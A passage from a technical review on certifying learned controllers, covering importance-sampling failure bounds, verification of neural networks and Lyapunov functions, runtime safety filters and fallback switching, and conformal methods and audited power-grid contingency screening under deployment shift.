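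P(fail) ≤ weighted average + √( 2V ln(2/β) / N ) + [ 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)) ] × [ 1 / (1 − α) ]

V is the variance of the weighted results, and β is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. (The theorem in the paper prints the square root over both of the last two terms, but the proof gives this version.)

For the admission service, with 10,000 runs from an even mixture at 95% confidence, the last term alone is about 0.0017, which is 86 times the true failure rate of 0.00002. Choosing a better targeted distribution does not reduce this term, and bringing it down to the true rate would take about 860,000 runs. By contrast, 10,000 ordinary random hours have an 82% chance of containing no failure, in which case the zero-failure formula would give a limit of 0.0003.

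The new bound is tighter than the binomial one when there are enough runs to make the last term small and the weighting has greatly reduced V. In the example, even with a targeted distribution that covers stressed hours perfectly, this takes about 4.7 million runs, by which point plain sampling would have produced more than 90 failures. A smaller α reduces the number of runs needed because it lowers the largest possible weight. With α at 0.15, about 1.4 million runs are enough.

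If the tester knows the share of stressed hours, treating stressed and ordinary hours separately is better. With 5,000 hours of each and 97.5% confidence in each limit, the overall limit is about 0.0008, less than half of 0.0017. Nearly all of it comes from uncertainty about the ordinary hours.

Dietrich and colleagues tested their method on two simulated systems. In the first, a car with adaptive cruise control has to brake behind another. The supposedly safe conditions were based on braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car braked at only 3. The true failure rate, estimated from 100 million plain runs, was 0.00845. The gap between the weighted bound and this rate shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of runs. The gap for the binomial bound shrank with the square root of that number, so ten times as many runs reduced it only about threefold.

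The second system was a small drone with 12 state variables that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs, with α at 0.15 and a one-in-a-million chance of error, the weighted bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound was 0.0143. The true rate was about 0.0137, so the weighted bound was much tighter, even though the learned region missed some failures.

Both systems fail about 1% of the time, often enough for plain testing to work well. Estimating the cruise control's failure rate with a 10% relative error takes fewer than 12,000 plain runs. The experiments therefore support the method for moderately rare failures, but not for a rate like 0.00002, where the last term is a problem.

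### Tests of a commercial truck

Researchers have mostly tried these techniques on simple academic controllers. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) worked with the company Torc Robotics to test the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In a simulator, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position.

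Plain sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took more than 26 hours. Adaptive stress testing produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, but they tended to follow a single pattern. In diffusion-based failure sampling, a neural network repeatedly generates error sequences and learns from the most dangerous 30%. This method produced collisions in about 3% of 300 runs, but they were more varied and more probable under the error model. In four of its nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the other vehicle. The researchers attribute the other five to the planner.

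These percentages are failure rates under the search, like the 700 failures in 1,000 hours at the start. Despite the paper's title, they don't estimate how often the truck would crash in service. Converting them to a real rate would require a weight for every run, and the paper does not report a weighted rate. Applying the zero-failure formula to the plain runs gives an upper limit of 0.15% on the collision rate in this scenario, at 95% confidence and under the assumed measurement errors.

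Those errors are also assumed rather than measured from the truck's sensors. Warner and colleagues used a bell curve whose width grows with distance, reaching 2 metres lengthwise for a vehicle 50 metres ahead, and treat it as the worst that a sensor specification would allow. They argue that a sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe. This is reasonable for the size of the errors but less so for their timing. The researchers found that a cut-in collision required a bias to the left. The model draws a new error at each step, so ten errors in a row to the left have a probability of about one in 1,000. If a real sensor's error lasted for all ten steps, the probability would be one in two.

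### A failure region that nobody sampled

The most dangerous mistake in importance sampling is to miss a whole kind of failure, because the estimate can still look precise. Suppose that in one hour in 10,000, a fault cuts the service's capacity enough to cause a failure at ordinary load. The true failure rate is then 0.00012, six times the earlier figure. A tester who runs 1,000 hours, half from the nominal distribution and half stressed, has only about a 5% chance of drawing such a fault. In the other 95% of test campaigns, the estimate is about 0.00002, with an apparent relative error of around 10%. In the 5% that include the fault, one failure with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 0.002. The estimate is therefore correct on average across campaigns, even though it is far too low in nearly all of them.

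*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that an estimate can look precise and still be far too low, even in a simple case. In its example, a quantity follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails when that quantity is above 4 or below −3. A tester who knows only about the upper limit draws samples centred on 4. After 1,000 runs, the estimated failure probability is about 0.00003, with an apparent relative error of 7%. The true probability is 0.0014, about 44 times the estimate. Each run has only about a one in a trillion chance of falling below −3, so running the test for longer would not reveal the problem.

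Subset simulation has the same weakness. Its first 1,000 random hours have a 90% chance of containing no capacity fault. The later chains start from the slowest of those hours and alter them slightly, so they could easily miss the fault too. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, points out that the method relies on non-obvious assumptions about the shape of the failure region. According to *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026), subset simulation can also overlook important regions and underestimate the failure probability.

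Arief and colleagues estimate an upper bound instead. They train a neural network to draw a boundary around the failures, and set the boundary so that a condition counts as safe only if the controller has passed a test in a harsher one. All other conditions count as possible failures. They then apply importance sampling to this enlarged failure region, drawing samples around each locally most likely point in it. If the network is poor, the bound is too high but still valid.

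The guarantee holds only if making conditions harsher never turns a failure into a pass. That is plausible for a steady arrival rate, since a controller that fails at 99 requests a second by admitting them all will also fail at 120. It isn't true in general. Gusts of intermediate length were the worst for Weiser's solar aircraft, and many of the fastest inputs in Mandrioli and colleagues' drone tests were comparatively harmless.

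### Rare conditions with little data

Every weight contains p(x), the probability of the conditions in service, which nobody knows well for conditions that have hardly ever occurred. Most of these methods assume that the nominal distribution is known, and Sinha and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. In Lipkis and Agogino's drone problem, random gusts typically change the drone's height by 1 metre per step. If the typical change were 1.1 metres, the failure probability would be more than 50 times as high. A 10% error in an ordinary measurement would therefore matter far more than any sampling error.

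Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied how much data is needed to estimate the probability that the sum of several random quantities exceeds a high limit, using only a sample of past values for each quantity. The amount needed depended on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly extreme values become rarer.

With a light tail, such as that of a bell curve, a large total usually comes from many values that are each a little high, which are common in ordinary data, whereas with a heavy tail it usually comes from one enormous value that may be missing from the data. For a sum of ten quantities and a true probability of about one in 100,000, estimates from 100,000 data points were mostly within 50% of the truth for light tails but much too low for heavy tails. For a sum of 100 quantities and a probability of one in 10 million,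 most estimates for the heaviest tails were close to zero, even with 100 million data points.

Ordinary traffic logs from an online service contain useful evidence about busy hours if those hours arise because many customers happen to arrive at once. But if they arise because one notification reaches every customer's phone, logs from before the first such notification contain almost no evidence of them.

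The bootstrap, a common way to measure uncertainty, makes matters worse here because it repeatedly resamples the existing data and measures how much the estimate varies. In the example, five years of logs have a 42% chance of containing no hour above 98 arrivals a second. If they contain none, every resample would give a failure rate of zero, with no apparent uncertainty. Huang, Lam and Liu found that the bootstrap vastly understated the uncertainty for heavy tails. Fitting a special curve to the largest values helped somewhat but introduced errors of its own. More usefully, they found that a standard estimate of how heavy the tail is could identify cases that needed more data.

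If the five years of logs contain one hour above 98, the estimated failure rate is about 0.000023, but the 95% upper limit is 0.00011, nearly five times as high. Simulating more stressed hours can't reduce that limit, because it comes from the service logs. The limit holds only if the logged hours are independent and future traffic resembles past traffic. DNV similarly notes that the bound from Dietrich and colleagues' method depends on a suitable nominal distribution and a sufficiently realistic simulator. A certificate should therefore state where p(x) came from and give the failure rate for several plausible versions of it. The tester can calculate these rates without new simulations by reweighting the completed runs, provided those runs cover the conditions that matter under each version.

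## Proofs, run-time limits and fallback controllers

An estimated failure rate depends on the probabilities that the tester assigns to rare conditions. A proof covers every condition in a stated region, however rare, so it doesn't require these probabilities.

A user gives a neural network verifier a range of inputs and an output that should never occur. The verifier either finds an input in the range that produces this output or proves that none exists (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024, *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*). For the admission controller, the range could be 98 to 400 arrivals a second with any queue up to 1,000, and the forbidden output could be admitting more than 98 requests a second. A proof would cover every overload in that range, including those absent from training and testing.

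*C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) builds proofs about single decisions into the training of a congestion controller. One example property is that the controller should not allow more data in transit after a period of long queueing delays. The verifier passes a whole interval of delays through the controller's neural network and calculates an interval that must contain every possible output. Training then rewards the controller for bringing that interval closer to the permitted range. In tests, the 95th-percentile queueing delay was up to 78% lower than with Orca, the learned controller it builds on. But the certificates cover the controller's outputs and not the resulting queue, so a controller that never speeds up during a long delay could still hold a rate that is too high to clear the queue.

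### A robot arm with four state variables

To prove that a closed loop settles over time, engineers often look for a Lyapunov function. This energy-like quantity is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it always decreases as the system moves.

In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) train a second neural network to act as the Lyapunov function for a given controller. This network divides the possible states into regions with flat sides, and its output is a linear function within each region. A linear function is lowest at a corner of its region, so checking the corners is enough to prove that the output is positive throughout. Its slope is also constant, so the program only has to show that the system always moves in a direction that lowers the output. If a region fails, the program adds the failing state to the training data and tries again.

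The largest learned controller in the experiments has four layers of 64 neurons and moves a two-link robot arm. The arm's state consists of two joint angles, each within 22.5 degrees of the target, and two joint speeds. The Lyapunov network divided this range into 3,010 regions. Training and proving the network took about 53 minutes on average in successful runs. Checking a completed Lyapunov function took 143 seconds, whereas two leading general-purpose verifiers had not finished after an hour.

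Yarbrough and colleagues describe the whole range as certified, which seems too broad. An arm that is still moving outward at the edge of the range leaves it immediately, and the proof doesn't cover what happens next. The proof guarantees a return to the target for starting states inside a contour of the Lyapunov function that lies entirely within the range.

The method also requires exact equations of motion that are smooth and have a single resting state. A queue's equations aren't smooth, because its length cannot fall below zero, and it has no resting state when the service admits more than it can process. Delays make a proof harder by enlarging the state. If a controller acts ten times a second on readings that are two seconds old, the state has to include 20 steps of readings still in transit, far more than the arm's four variables. A proof for the admission service would also need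 a model of how clients retry.

Larger networks also make the calculation harder. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a Lyapunov network of this kind is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls verification with many state variables an open challenge for the field. Some researchers simplify the system instead. In one benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a small neural network trained to imitate a quadrotor drone replaces the drone's equations. A proof on that benchmark applies to the imitating network, and someone still has to bound how much that network differs from the drone.

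### Checking each action as the controller runs

A checking layer that constrains each action only has to look one step ahead, so it can work with controllers that are far too large to verify. ReGuard's rules do this for conditions in which a search has already found failures. The framework in *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* checks every action, in five steps:

1. The controller proposes how much of each class of traffic to serve and how much to discard.
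2. The checking layer calculates the largest backlog consistent with its latest reading, a declared limit on arrivals, and the traffic removed since.
3. It sets the constraints for this time step. Service must fit within capacity, each backlog must stay below a cap, and protected classes must get a minimum share. Once a backlog passes a warning level, the system must also remove more traffic than can arrive.
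4. It chooses the permitted action closest to the proposal, which mathematicians call a projection. A proposal that already meets the constraints goes through unchanged.
5. It carries out the action and records a status flag. If no action meets all the constraints, the flag is "infeasible", and the layer uses a compromise between staying close to the proposal and keeping the violation small.

The constraint on the backlog is:

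served + refused ≥ backlog + largest permitted arrivals − backlog cap

The shortfall is called slack. Suppose the admission service uses one-second steps, a cap of 50 waiting requests and a declared limit of 120 arrivals a second. Suppose also that the controller proposes at every step to serve 100 requests and refuse none.

| Backlog | Refusals allowed | Removals needed | Action | Status | Slack |
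|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Any number | 100 | Serve 100 | Certified | 0 |
| 50 | Any number | 120 | Serve 100, refuse 20 | Certified | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 120 | Serve 100, refuse 10 | Infeasible | 10 |
| 60 | 10 | 130 | Serve 100, refuse 10 | Infeasible | 20 |

If 120 requests keep arriving each second and the service may refuse only 10 of them, slack grows by 10 every second. After a minute, 650 requests are waiting.

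Old readings make the layer more cautious. Suppose the latest reading is three seconds old and showed 10 requests waiting, and the service has completed 100 a second since then. Up to 360 more could have arrived, so as many as 70 might be waiting, and the layer refuses 40 requests in the next second. If only 100 a second actually arrived, the queue still holds 10 requests and the refusals were unnecessary.

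In simulations with delayed readings and actions, the unchecked controller and a simple rule that clipped its actions both reacted late, and backlogs exceeded their limits earlier and for longer. The checking layer reduced these violations as long as the constraints had a solution. Without guaranteed minimum shares, a poor controller could starve urgent traffic while bulk traffic appeared to do unusually well. The layer made little difference when proposals were harmless, including when the controller chose its actions at random. The paper shows these comparisons in charts without stating the values, and the simulator does not model how a real network card or operating system schedules packets. The calculation takes about 37 microseconds for 128 queues, excluding the time to collect readings and produce a proposal.

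### When the constraints have no solution

As simulated demand rose beyond capacity, the share of infeasible steps rose sharply and backlogs grew. The framework gives no safety guarantee for those steps, so operators lose the guarantee under overload, when they most want it. An accurate flag and a record of slack help engineers afterwards, but they don't shorten waits.

How early this happens depends on what the system may refuse. The paper proves that if refusals are unlimited, a solution exists whenever the guaranteed minimum shares fit within capacity. The admission service must serve at least 90 requests a second when that many arrive, and its capacity is 100. At 120 arrivals a second, it can meet both this guarantee and the backlog cap by refusing the excess. If a fault cuts capacity to 81, it can no longer serve 90, so the operator has to decide in advance which guarantee to break under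 overload. Many physical systems, such as an aircraft hit by a gust, have no equivalent of a refusal.

The declared limit on arrivals is another weak point. If 300 requests arrive in a second when the limit is 120, the layer records a breach only after they have arrived. Clients that retry after a refusal make breaches more likely. A higher limit reduces breaches but causes more needless refusals.

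### When to hand over to a fallback

The Simplex architecture replaces the controller instead of correcting each action. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. They must design the switching rule separately for each system, and it is the hardest part to get right.

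The monitor must switch while the fallback can still recover, because switching once the limit is broken is too late. Kang calls a state "irrecoverable" if it is safe in itself but every possible action from it eventually leads to an unsafe state.

In the admission service, as calculated earlier, response times become too old for the certificate once 200 requests are waiting. If the fallback takes a few seconds to have any effect, the latest safe moment to switch is when the queue reaches:

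switching threshold = queue limit − (arrivals − capacity) × delay

With a three-second delay, the threshold is 140 at 120 arrivals a second and 20 at 160. At 300 arrivals a second it is −400, so even switching with an empty queue would be too late. The only remedies then are a faster fallback or a limit on arrivals upstream.

A threshold of 20 would repeatedly trigger the fallback when nothing was wrong. When the service admits a steady 95 requests a second, random variation alone puts 20 or more requests in it about 36% of the time, compared with 0.08% for 140 or more. If the fallback admits at most 80 a second, the service would turn away 15 requests a second while the fallback was in control. The threshold for returning control to the main controller should be lower than the one for switching to the fallback, or the two may keep swapping.

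*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) groups methods for deriving a switching rule into three categories. Engineers can work out a formula in advance, as above, which takes almost no computing but often looks only one control period ahead. They can store a fixed set of states from which the fallback is known to recover. Or the monitor can check during operation whether recovery is still possible, which is less wasteful but uses computing time that an overloaded machine may not have.

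The fallback also needs to fail for different reasons from the main controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicating learned components gives little protection against faults the copies share, and Grosvenor and colleagues report that the shared faults nuclear engineers worry about most are software faults in identical copies. Ariane 5's backup unit was an identical copy of the main unit. For the admission service, a fallback that reads the queue length would be safer than one that uses the same late response times as the main controller.

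### Deploy, reject or abstain

An operator can also choose between a learned controller and a fallback before service begins. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) does this with a contract that specifies a mix of 70% nominal and 30% stressed conditions and an acceptable failure rate of 5%. A scenario counts as a failure if its score, based on rule violations, their severity and recovery time, falls below a threshold.

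The method first searches for the boundary between scenarios the controller passes and those it fails, concentrating on parts of the boundary that matter under the contract. A neural network converts the results into a predicted risk. The method then adds a safety margin for errors in this prediction, calculated from tests of 500 other controllers on fresh scenarios drawn from the contract's mix.

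| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Predicted risk plus margin is at most 5% | Deploy |
| Predicted risk alone is above 5% | Do not deploy |
| Anything else | Abstain and use the fallback |

The researchers tested the method on a simulated paper mill and on Tennessee Eastman, a standard simulated chemical plant. Of the controllers it deployed, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. The method reached a definite decision in 88.6% of cases and abstained in the rest. Without the option to abstain, the unsafe share rose to 16.4%, so most of the benefit comes from abstaining.

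The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. It guarantees at most a 10% chance that a controller is both unsafe and deployed. If the method deploys 40 of 100 controllers, 10 of those 40, or a quarter, could be unsafe. If fewer than 10% of the candidates are unsafe, deploying all of them would also meet the limit.

The guarantee also applies only to the contract's mix of conditions. A controller with a 5% failure rate under the contract could fail only in stressed cases or only in nominal ones.

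| Where the failures occur | Failure rate there | Overall rate, 30% stressed | Overall rate, 60% stressed | Overall rate, 0.01% stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed cases only | 16.7% | 5% | 10% | 0.002% |
| Nominal cases only | 7.1% | 5% | 2.9% | 7.1% |

The first controller breaks the 5% limit if stress becomes more common, and the second breaks it if stress becomes less common, even though service is then easier. This is another reason to give stressed conditions their own limit. Jang and colleagues found that the unsafe share of deployed controllers rose to 7.2% when conditions differed from the contract by 10%, and to 19.4% without recalibration when they differed by 30%.

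Abstaining is only as safe as the fallback controller. Here the fallback is a version of robust model predictive control, a conventional method that plans ahead with a model and allows for errors. The standard version had an unsafe rate of 11.2% in the same tests. The fallback version has tighter limits and may have a lower rate, but it should go through the same tests as the controller it replaces.

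### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A monitor can switch to the fallback controller when inputs differ too much from the training data, instead of when a physical quantity such as queue length reaches a limit. Detectors of this kind have serious weaknesses, although they seem well suited to a controller that never trained under stress.

A detector usually learns from the same data as the controller, so a shift in conditions can make it unreliable too, as Kang acknowledges of her own method. Her results also depended heavily on the method's threshold. A simulated hopping robot fell over when the threshold was too permissive and stood still when it was too strict. The controller's own confidence is an even weaker signal because, as Grosvenor and colleagues note, a learned model can assign high confidence to wrong outputs in conditions it wasn't trained on.

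Measuring disagreement between several networks is more promising. Amir and colleagues train many networks independently for the same task, expecting correct decisions to be more alike than mistakes. A verifier finds the largest disagreement between each pair over a chosen range of inputs, and the method repeatedly discards the quarter of the networks that disagree most with the rest. This picked out networks that worked beyond their training data, including versions of Aurora, a learned congestion controller. But networks with the same gap in their training can agree on a mistake, which is also a weakness of a vote among several controllers.

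The hardest case for a detector is when every reading is ordinary but the combination is new. Suppose 60 requests arrive each second, a typical rate, and 40 are in the service. In a busy hour, with 93 arrivals a second, 40 or more are present about 5% of the time, so that reading is ordinary too. But at 60 arrivals a second, random variation would produce 40 about once in a billion readings, so the likely explanation is a fault that has cut capacity. A detector that compares each reading separately with its usual range would raise no alarm.

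A detector that learns which combinations are normal could catch the problem, but it needs far more data. Most of the 2,187 combinations counted earlier will be missing from the training record, and many of those are harmless. A better monitor checks relationships that engineers already know. In this example, it could count completed requests while others are waiting, which would show that the service is completing only about 60 a second instead of 100. This approach works only for relationships that somebody thought to include.

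Most false alarms would not turn customers away, because the fallback admits up to 80 requests a second and only 9% of hours in the test record were busier than that. A detector that raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary hours would produce about 100 for every stressed hour, and about nine of those would turn customers away. False alarms would do more harm if the operators got used to ignoring them.

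### Testing the fallback when every copy needs it

The confirmation backlog in Waymo's fleet during the San Francisco power cut shows why a fallback that works for one copy needs to be tested separately with many copies. Suppose the fallback takes over the admission service and sends the requests it can't admit to a reserve service shared by all copies. The reserve can handle 500 requests a second. If each copy receives 120 requests a second, it admits 80 and sends on 40. The reserve can handle the 480 requests a second from 12 copies, but not the 520 from 13. If all 100 copies switch to the fallback at once, the reserve receives 4,000 requests a second, eight times its capacity.

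The tester should first list everything the fallback shares between copies, such as staff, spare servers, a database or a radio link. Next, the tester should trigger the fallback in one copy, then in 5, 12, 13 and so on, until something fails. The certificate can then state the largest number of copies that may need the fallback at the same time.

Triggers other than high demand are also worth testing, because a faulty software update or a false alarm from the detector can make every copy switch at once under ordinary load. In the overload tests, each copy should start with its queue at the switching threshold, because the fallback will take over in that state. The simulated clients in these tests should retry refused requests.

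The test has to continue until the main controllers have resumed control. If 100 copies switch back in the same second, they may all start admitting more requests together and trigger the fallback again, so it may be necessary to stagger the switch by a few seconds per copy.

A simultaneous switch of 100 copies counts as one observation, so putting a 5% limit on the fallback's failure rate in such events again takes 59 trials without a failure. The surges, faults and starting states in those trials need to vary as they would in service. On a simulator that runs an hour of one copy's traffic in a second, 59 one-hour trials with 100 copies would take a little over an hour and a half.

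## Keeping the certificate valid when conditions shift

An operator who relies on a certificate months after the tests assumes that the old cases still resemble the new ones. Statisticians call the precise version of this assumption exchangeability, which means that swapping any of the cases leaves their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. So are hours drawn without replacement from a fixed pool, although they aren't independent, because each draw changes what is left.

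A technique called conformal prediction uses exchangeability to set limits without assuming any particular shape for the data. Suppose an engineer wants a warning level for the number of requests in the admission service, and accepts that 5% of readings will exceed it. The engineer takes 99 well-spaced readings and sorts them. If the next reading is exchangeable with these, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th lowest of the old ones. In general, the warning level is the old reading with this rank, counting from the lowest:

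rank = (number of old readings + 1) × (1 − tolerated share), rounded up

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 readings the engineer might have taken. For any one set, the true share would typically be between 3% and 7%.

A new controller can break exchangeability even if demand stays the same. Suppose 97 requests arrive each second and the controller admits 90 of them. Under the queueing formula's assumptions, the service holds more than 28 requests about 5% of the time, so the warning level would be close to 28. If a new version admits all 97, the service holds more than 28 requests about 41% of the time. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls a shift caused by changing the controller "endogenous".

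### Surroundings that react to the controller

The shift is harder to predict when people or other machines respond to what the controller does. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulated a car passing a pedestrian who moves away from it. A fixed forecast predicted the pedestrian's path but did not account for the car's influence. The car had to stay outside a margin around that forecast, which was wide enough to contain the pedestrian's real path in 90% of runs.

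With a margin calibrated once and never updated, the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed inside it fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating after each change of plan didn't solve the problem immediately, because each new margin fitted the previous plan. The researchers therefore add an allowance for the next change:

new margin = margin calibrated on the current plan + β × size of the change in plan

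Here β limits how far the pedestrian's path can move for a given change in the car's actions. This method kept the share at 90% or above, with a margin of about 0.78 in the simulation's distance units, compared with 0.54 for the outdated one.

A pedestrian can be outside the margin without being hit, and in the study's other experiment, with six drones, there were no collisions even with the outdated margins. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour. A controller update therefore doesn't always invalidate the old evidence, but knowing in advance whether it will requires a value for β. For the admission service, β would have to account for how clients retry when the controller refuses more of them.

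Safety devices can cause the same kind of shift. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, calibrated the point at which a simulated overtaking car hands control to a learned safe controller. They trained five versions and ran each 50 times. The version with the largest safety margin hit another vehicle or left the road in 22% of runs, compared with 2% for the best version. They attribute this to very early handovers, which put the safe controller in states that were rare in its training. They recommend certifying the finished combination on fresh runs. If none of those runs fails, their formula gives the same limit as the zero-failure formula.

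### Reweighting the old cases

If an analyst knows how conditions have changed, the old evidence may still be usable. Each old case gets a weight, as in importance sampling: its new probability divided by its old one. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) gives the formula for weighted conformal prediction:

share of an old case = its weight / (sum of the old weights + weight of the new case)

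The remaining share belongs to the new case, and the method treats it as an infinitely bad result to keep the limit cautious.

Large weights reduce the effective amount of test data. A type of hour that made up 0.05% of the old data and makes up about 1% of current service has a weight of about 21. According to *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), any error bound that scales with the largest weight would then be only as tight as if there were 1/21 as much old data, so the 3,000 test hours would count as 143. None of those hours was stressed, so reweighting them cannot represent an overload.

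Reweighting also assumes that the probability of each result under given conditions stays the same. A fault that cuts the service's capacity breaks this assumption, because 80 arrivals a second then produce longer response times.

Usually the analyst has to estimate the weights, but they can be calculated exactly if only the controller has changed and both versions choose their actions at random with known probabilities. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights to decide how far a new controller may depart from a trusted one. Suppose in some situation the old version refuses 2% of requests and the new one refuses 10%. Each recorded refusal then counts five times and each recorded admission about 0.92 times. The method caps these weights at a level the trusted version's data can support.

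The calculation requires the environment to stay the same, so it would not cover clients that retry more often. The experiments also concern tasks such as medical question answering and molecular design, which are very different from managing a queue or a power grid. If the old controller never refused a request, no weighting of its records can show what a refusal would have done.

### Thresholds that adapt

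An adaptive threshold needs no ratio of probabilities. It becomes stricter after each failure and slightly looser after each success. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse the usual rule:

new level = old level + γ × (target rate − error)

The level is the share of failures that the threshold should allow, the error is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of each step. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, each failure lowers the level by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001, so the level is stable only when one case in ten fails.

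Over a long enough period, the average failure rate approaches the target however conditions change, but this takes longer when results arrive late. With one case an hour for a year, and the numbers above, the bound guarantees an average within about 1 percentage point of the target if each result arrives before the next case. If results arrive a day late, the updates split into 24 separate sequences, one for each hour of the day, and the bound guarantees only an average within 25 percentage points of the target.

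A low average failure rate can also hide periods of frequent failure. A rate of 10% allows 876 failed hours a year, which could include every busy hour. When El Halabi and Brandt simulated abrupt changes, failures clustered after each change, and the clusters were generally more severe for larger changes and longer delays.

The rule also depends on the score still separating safe cases from unsafe ones. If both kinds get the same score, no threshold can exclude the unsafe cases without excluding the safe ones.

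### A random audit for power grids

In Jayakumar Manoharan's 2026 study, *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, even adaptive thresholds failed on two of the three test grids because the scores no longer separated safe cases from unsafe ones. The N-1 criterion requires a grid to survive the loss of any one of its N components, and Manoharan applies it to single power lines. A full power-flow calculation for one line outage takes about 12 milliseconds on the middle-sized grid, or roughly 3 seconds for all 268 outages that have to be considered. An operator would have to repeat these calculations for every action the controller proposes.

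The fast screen uses the flows before the outage and fixed factors to estimate how the lost line's power would spread over the other lines. Its score is the worst overload it predicts. With a budget of 15%, violations among the skipped outages reached 50% to 86% on the smallest and largest grids when thresholds were calibrated on past data. On the largest grid under stress, the screen predicted no overload for 97% of the outages that caused one. Manoharan rejects reweighting here because nobody knows the ratio of new to old probabilities once a controller has changed the grid's state.

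His alternative uses the screen only to decide which outages to check in full. At each control decision, it works as follows:

1. The screen scores every outage at the grid's current operating point.
2. The program draws a random sample of outages and runs the full calculation on them. This is the audit.
3. Starting with the strictest threshold, the program takes the audited outages that score below it and calculates an upper limit on the overload rate among all outages below it. If the limit is within the budget, the program moves on to the next, looser threshold. It stops at the first one that exceeds the budget.
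4. The program runs the full calculation on every outage above the last accepted threshold and skips the rest.

The upper limit comes from the binomial method. With 90% confidence, at most 15% of the outages below the final threshold would then overload a line. The guarantee holds for any controller and any screen, because the only randomness in the proof is the choice of which outages to audit. The program can accept a bad threshold only if it first accepts the strictest bad one, and the chance of that is at most 10%. If the screen is useless, the program checks everything, which is safe but takes longer.

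The audit includes some outages below the threshold, so the rate among the unchecked ones can be slightly higher than 15%. If the audit covered a fifth of the outages below the threshold, the limit is 15%/0.8, or 18.75%.

The smallest useful audit is one with no violations, and the zero-failure formula gives its size.

| Budget | Smallest clean audit at 90% confidence | Chance of a clean audit if the true rate equals the budget |
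|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 | 8.7% |
| 10% | 22 | 9.8% |
| 5% | 45 | 9.9% |

With 14 cases and a 15% budget, the chance would be 10.3%, just above the 10% that 90% confidence allows. Only audited outages below the threshold count towards these numbers. In the experiments, the program also tried eight audit sizes and kept the one that needed the fewest checks. Trying eight sizes requires more confidence in each, which raises the minimum from 15 cases to 27. The smallest grid has only 173 outages to consider, and with a 5% budget the program had to check them all.

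### Results on the largest grid

Manoharan compared the method with several alternatives on the largest grid after a shift in conditions, with a budget of 15%.

| Method | Violations among skipped outages | Outages checked in full |
|---|---|---|
| Standard screen | 33.5% | 1% |
| Standard screen with a 10% safety margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Threshold calibrated on past data | 67.1% | 0% |
| Highest-scoring outages, same number of checks as the audited method | 6.8% | 47% |
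| Audited method | 1.1% | 47% |

Checking the highest-scoring outages also stayed within the budget, but an operator couldn't have known without an audit that 47% was enough.

The paper gives two figures for the computation used on the largest grid at the same budget, 47% in two tables and 23% in another. The 47% figure is more credible because it appears twice and fits the paper's statement that the method ran between 25% and 71% of the full calculations across the three grids. The paper also labels the comparison above as a shift caused by a controller, but its text attributes the shift in these experiments to changes in load.

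A separate test on the middle-sized grid replaced the controller with one that minimised generation costs and ignored possible outages. The share of outages that would overload a line rose from 30% to 61%. With a threshold calibrated under the old controller, violations among skipped outages reached 16.6%. The audited method kept them to 4.3%, but it had to check 84% of outages, which removed most of the saving in checks.

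### What the audit doesn't guarantee

The guarantee limits the share of skipped outages that would overload a line, so a 15% budget allows 150 such outages among 1,000 skipped. One of them could be far more serious than the rest. Manoharan suggests always checking a short list of high-impact outages, and doesn't offer the method as a replacement for checking every outage where the rules require them all to pass.

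The 90% confidence applies to each decision separately. If the controller acts every five minutes, it makes 288 decisions a day, and about 29 of them could exceed the budget without contradicting the guarantee. For 90% confidence in all of a day's decisions together, a clean audit at a 15% budget must cover at least 50 outages instead of 15.

The method also relies on the power-flow model being accurate. If the model has the wrong limit for a line, every audit repeats the error. The guarantee covers overheated lines but not voltage, so it would not have addressed the overvoltage in the Spanish and Portuguese blackout. It also excludes outages that split the grid. The controller in the test was an optimisation program, and Manoharan leaves a full test with a trained controller to future work. The proof doesn't depend on the type of controller, but a trained one might move the grid to states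 where the screen is even less useful and the savings disappear.

### Results that arrive late

The grid audit is fast because it can calculate the result of a hypothetical outage in milliseconds. But in the admission service, nobody knows whether an hour has failed until it has ended and its last requests have finished.

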